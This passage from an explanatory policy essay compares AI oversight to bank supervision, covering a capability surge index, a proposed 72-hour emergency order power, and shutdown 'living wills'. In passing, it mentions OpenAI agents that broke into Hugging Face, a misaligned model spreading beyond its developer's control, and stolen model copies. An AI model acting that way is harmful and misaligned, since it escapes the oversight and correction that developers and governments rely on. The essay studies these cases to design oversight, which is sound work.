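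The developer must then isolate the agent from the network, suspend its ability to change software that other systems use, freeze its users and tools, and arrange independent tests. Outside testers with fine-tuning access would need about 840 more hours to make up the shortfall, which would take a team of five roughly four weeks. A false alarm would cause the same delay if testing hours were the only problem.

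Requirements also depend on how fast the whole sector is advancing. Under Basel III, regulators can require more capital when credit grows unusually fast compared with the economy. As a counterpart, Mehta proposes a capability surge index that would track how quickly the leading developers' combined compute-at-risk has risen over a window of weeks to a few quarters. Crossings of dangerous-capability thresholds and the rate of improvement on standard tests of AI agents would supplement the index as faster signals. The coordinator would have to respond publicly to the index but could decide how much to tighten requirements.

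If a test detected a sudden jump in capability, the fast trigger would let the coordinator act without waiting for the averages to move. The coordinator might also notice that several developers had crossed the same threshold at once, which no developer could see alone. The system would still miss a jump that happened between tests or in an ability nobody had thought to measure.

The slow measures have two weaknesses. First, autonomy and reach are scored relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the sector. If every developer's systems became twice as autonomous overnight, their scores would not change, and only the fast signals could register the jump. Second, requirements would relax during calm periods, which give little evidence about the next jump, for the reason Merton gave about option sellers who judge their risk from ordinary days. Mehta argues that rules that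 relax in calm periods are more likely to survive changes of government, and he may be right.

Reach is also hard to measure when it matters most. A fully isolated model would score close to zero, so Mehta sets a minimum value for very capable models and requires the coordinator to recalculate the score whenever a model's reach changes. In July 2026, OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until nine days after they broke in, so no coordinator could have recalculated their reach in time.

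Mehta concedes most of the general objections. Capability has no balance sheet to audit, and no market constantly reprices a developer's risk. AI may advance too quickly for the careful judgment that bank supervision relies on. Developers could manipulate the scores, as banks have done with their risk weights, and the system might give false assurance because its measures are "estimates layered on estimates". Nobody has tried the system, and he proposes a voluntary pilot with simulated incidents, hosted by US agencies that have no power to require reports or enforce the rules.

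### Emergency orders

A government could also keep a power to stop dangerous work that no rung covers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, proposed such a power in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026). Named senior officials could halt a model's development, internal use or release, order specific safeguards, or recall a model already in service. An order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force during an expedited court review, up to a fixed time limit. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold the order.

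Under the plan, government examiners working with the developers would have to report any imminent severe risk that the existing standards failed to address, and their report could justify an order. This requirement covers unexpected dangers that thresholds can't, because nobody has to identify them beforehand. The rest of the plan resembles the standing supervision of large banks, with minimum safety standards and regular examinations.

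An emergency power shortens only the last part of the response time. Someone still has to notice the danger, and in July 2026 that took OpenAI longer than the whole 72-hour period. OpenAI also took 26 days to confirm its suspicion about Astra, so a government that had stopped the work on the first day would have had to go to court within three days with little more than a suspicion. A judge might reasonably refuse to call that substantial evidence of imminent harm.

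ARI partly addresses this by requiring every developer to state in its framework when it will stop. If a developer and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, work would halt until they settled the dispute. Officials would then rarely need emergency orders, and developers would have to stop on weaker evidence than a court requires.

False alarms would do little harm if officials dropped them quickly, since a mistaken order would mean three days of lost work. The plan would cover only developers that have trained or started training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It would not cover a jump in capability in a smaller model from a smaller company. ARI acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability and wants the regulator to review the threshold regularly.

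The plan is a proposal, and this version of the power is untested in law. But ARI claims that the Trump administration already regularly prevents frontier releases, on criteria it has not specified. If so, the government already uses a similar power without the time limits or court review that the plan would add.

### Why a bank rescue has no AI counterpart

Bank regulators have some room for error because a central bank can lend after everything else has failed. Mehta points out that AI has no such lender of last resort. A run is a demand for cash, which a central bank can create, as the Swiss National Bank did for Credit Suisse. The losses from a failed bank are also mostly financial, so a government can decide afterwards who should bear them.

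Nothing comparable exists for a misaligned model that has spread beyond its developer's control, or for one whose files a thief has copied. A government can punish the thief or repair damaged computer systems, but however much it spends, it can't be sure of finding every copy.

Before that point, containing a model is easier than rescuing a bank, because the developer can switch the model off. Supervisors have good reason to hesitate before closing a bank, since closure freezes its business and may frighten depositors at other banks. A developer that stops a model early mainly loses time and money, although customers who depend on a released model would also lose the service.

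This difference affects where each ladder needs a safety margin. A bank can survive a late response if it has already placed collateral with the central bank, because it can then borrow in time. An AI developer must instead prepare ways to stop a model that take effect while the model is still on computers the developer controls.

Mehta therefore suggests that developers write shutdown and retirement plans, modeled on the "living wills" in which large banks describe how regulators could close them safely. Writing the plan would force a developer to find out which other systems depend on a model before it has to switch that model off. If the emergency never comes, the developer will have lost some staff time, as the FDIC does when it plans early for a bank failure that doesn't happen. Mehta adds that Anthropic's earlier promises to pause partly served this purpose until the 2026 rewrite replaced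 them.
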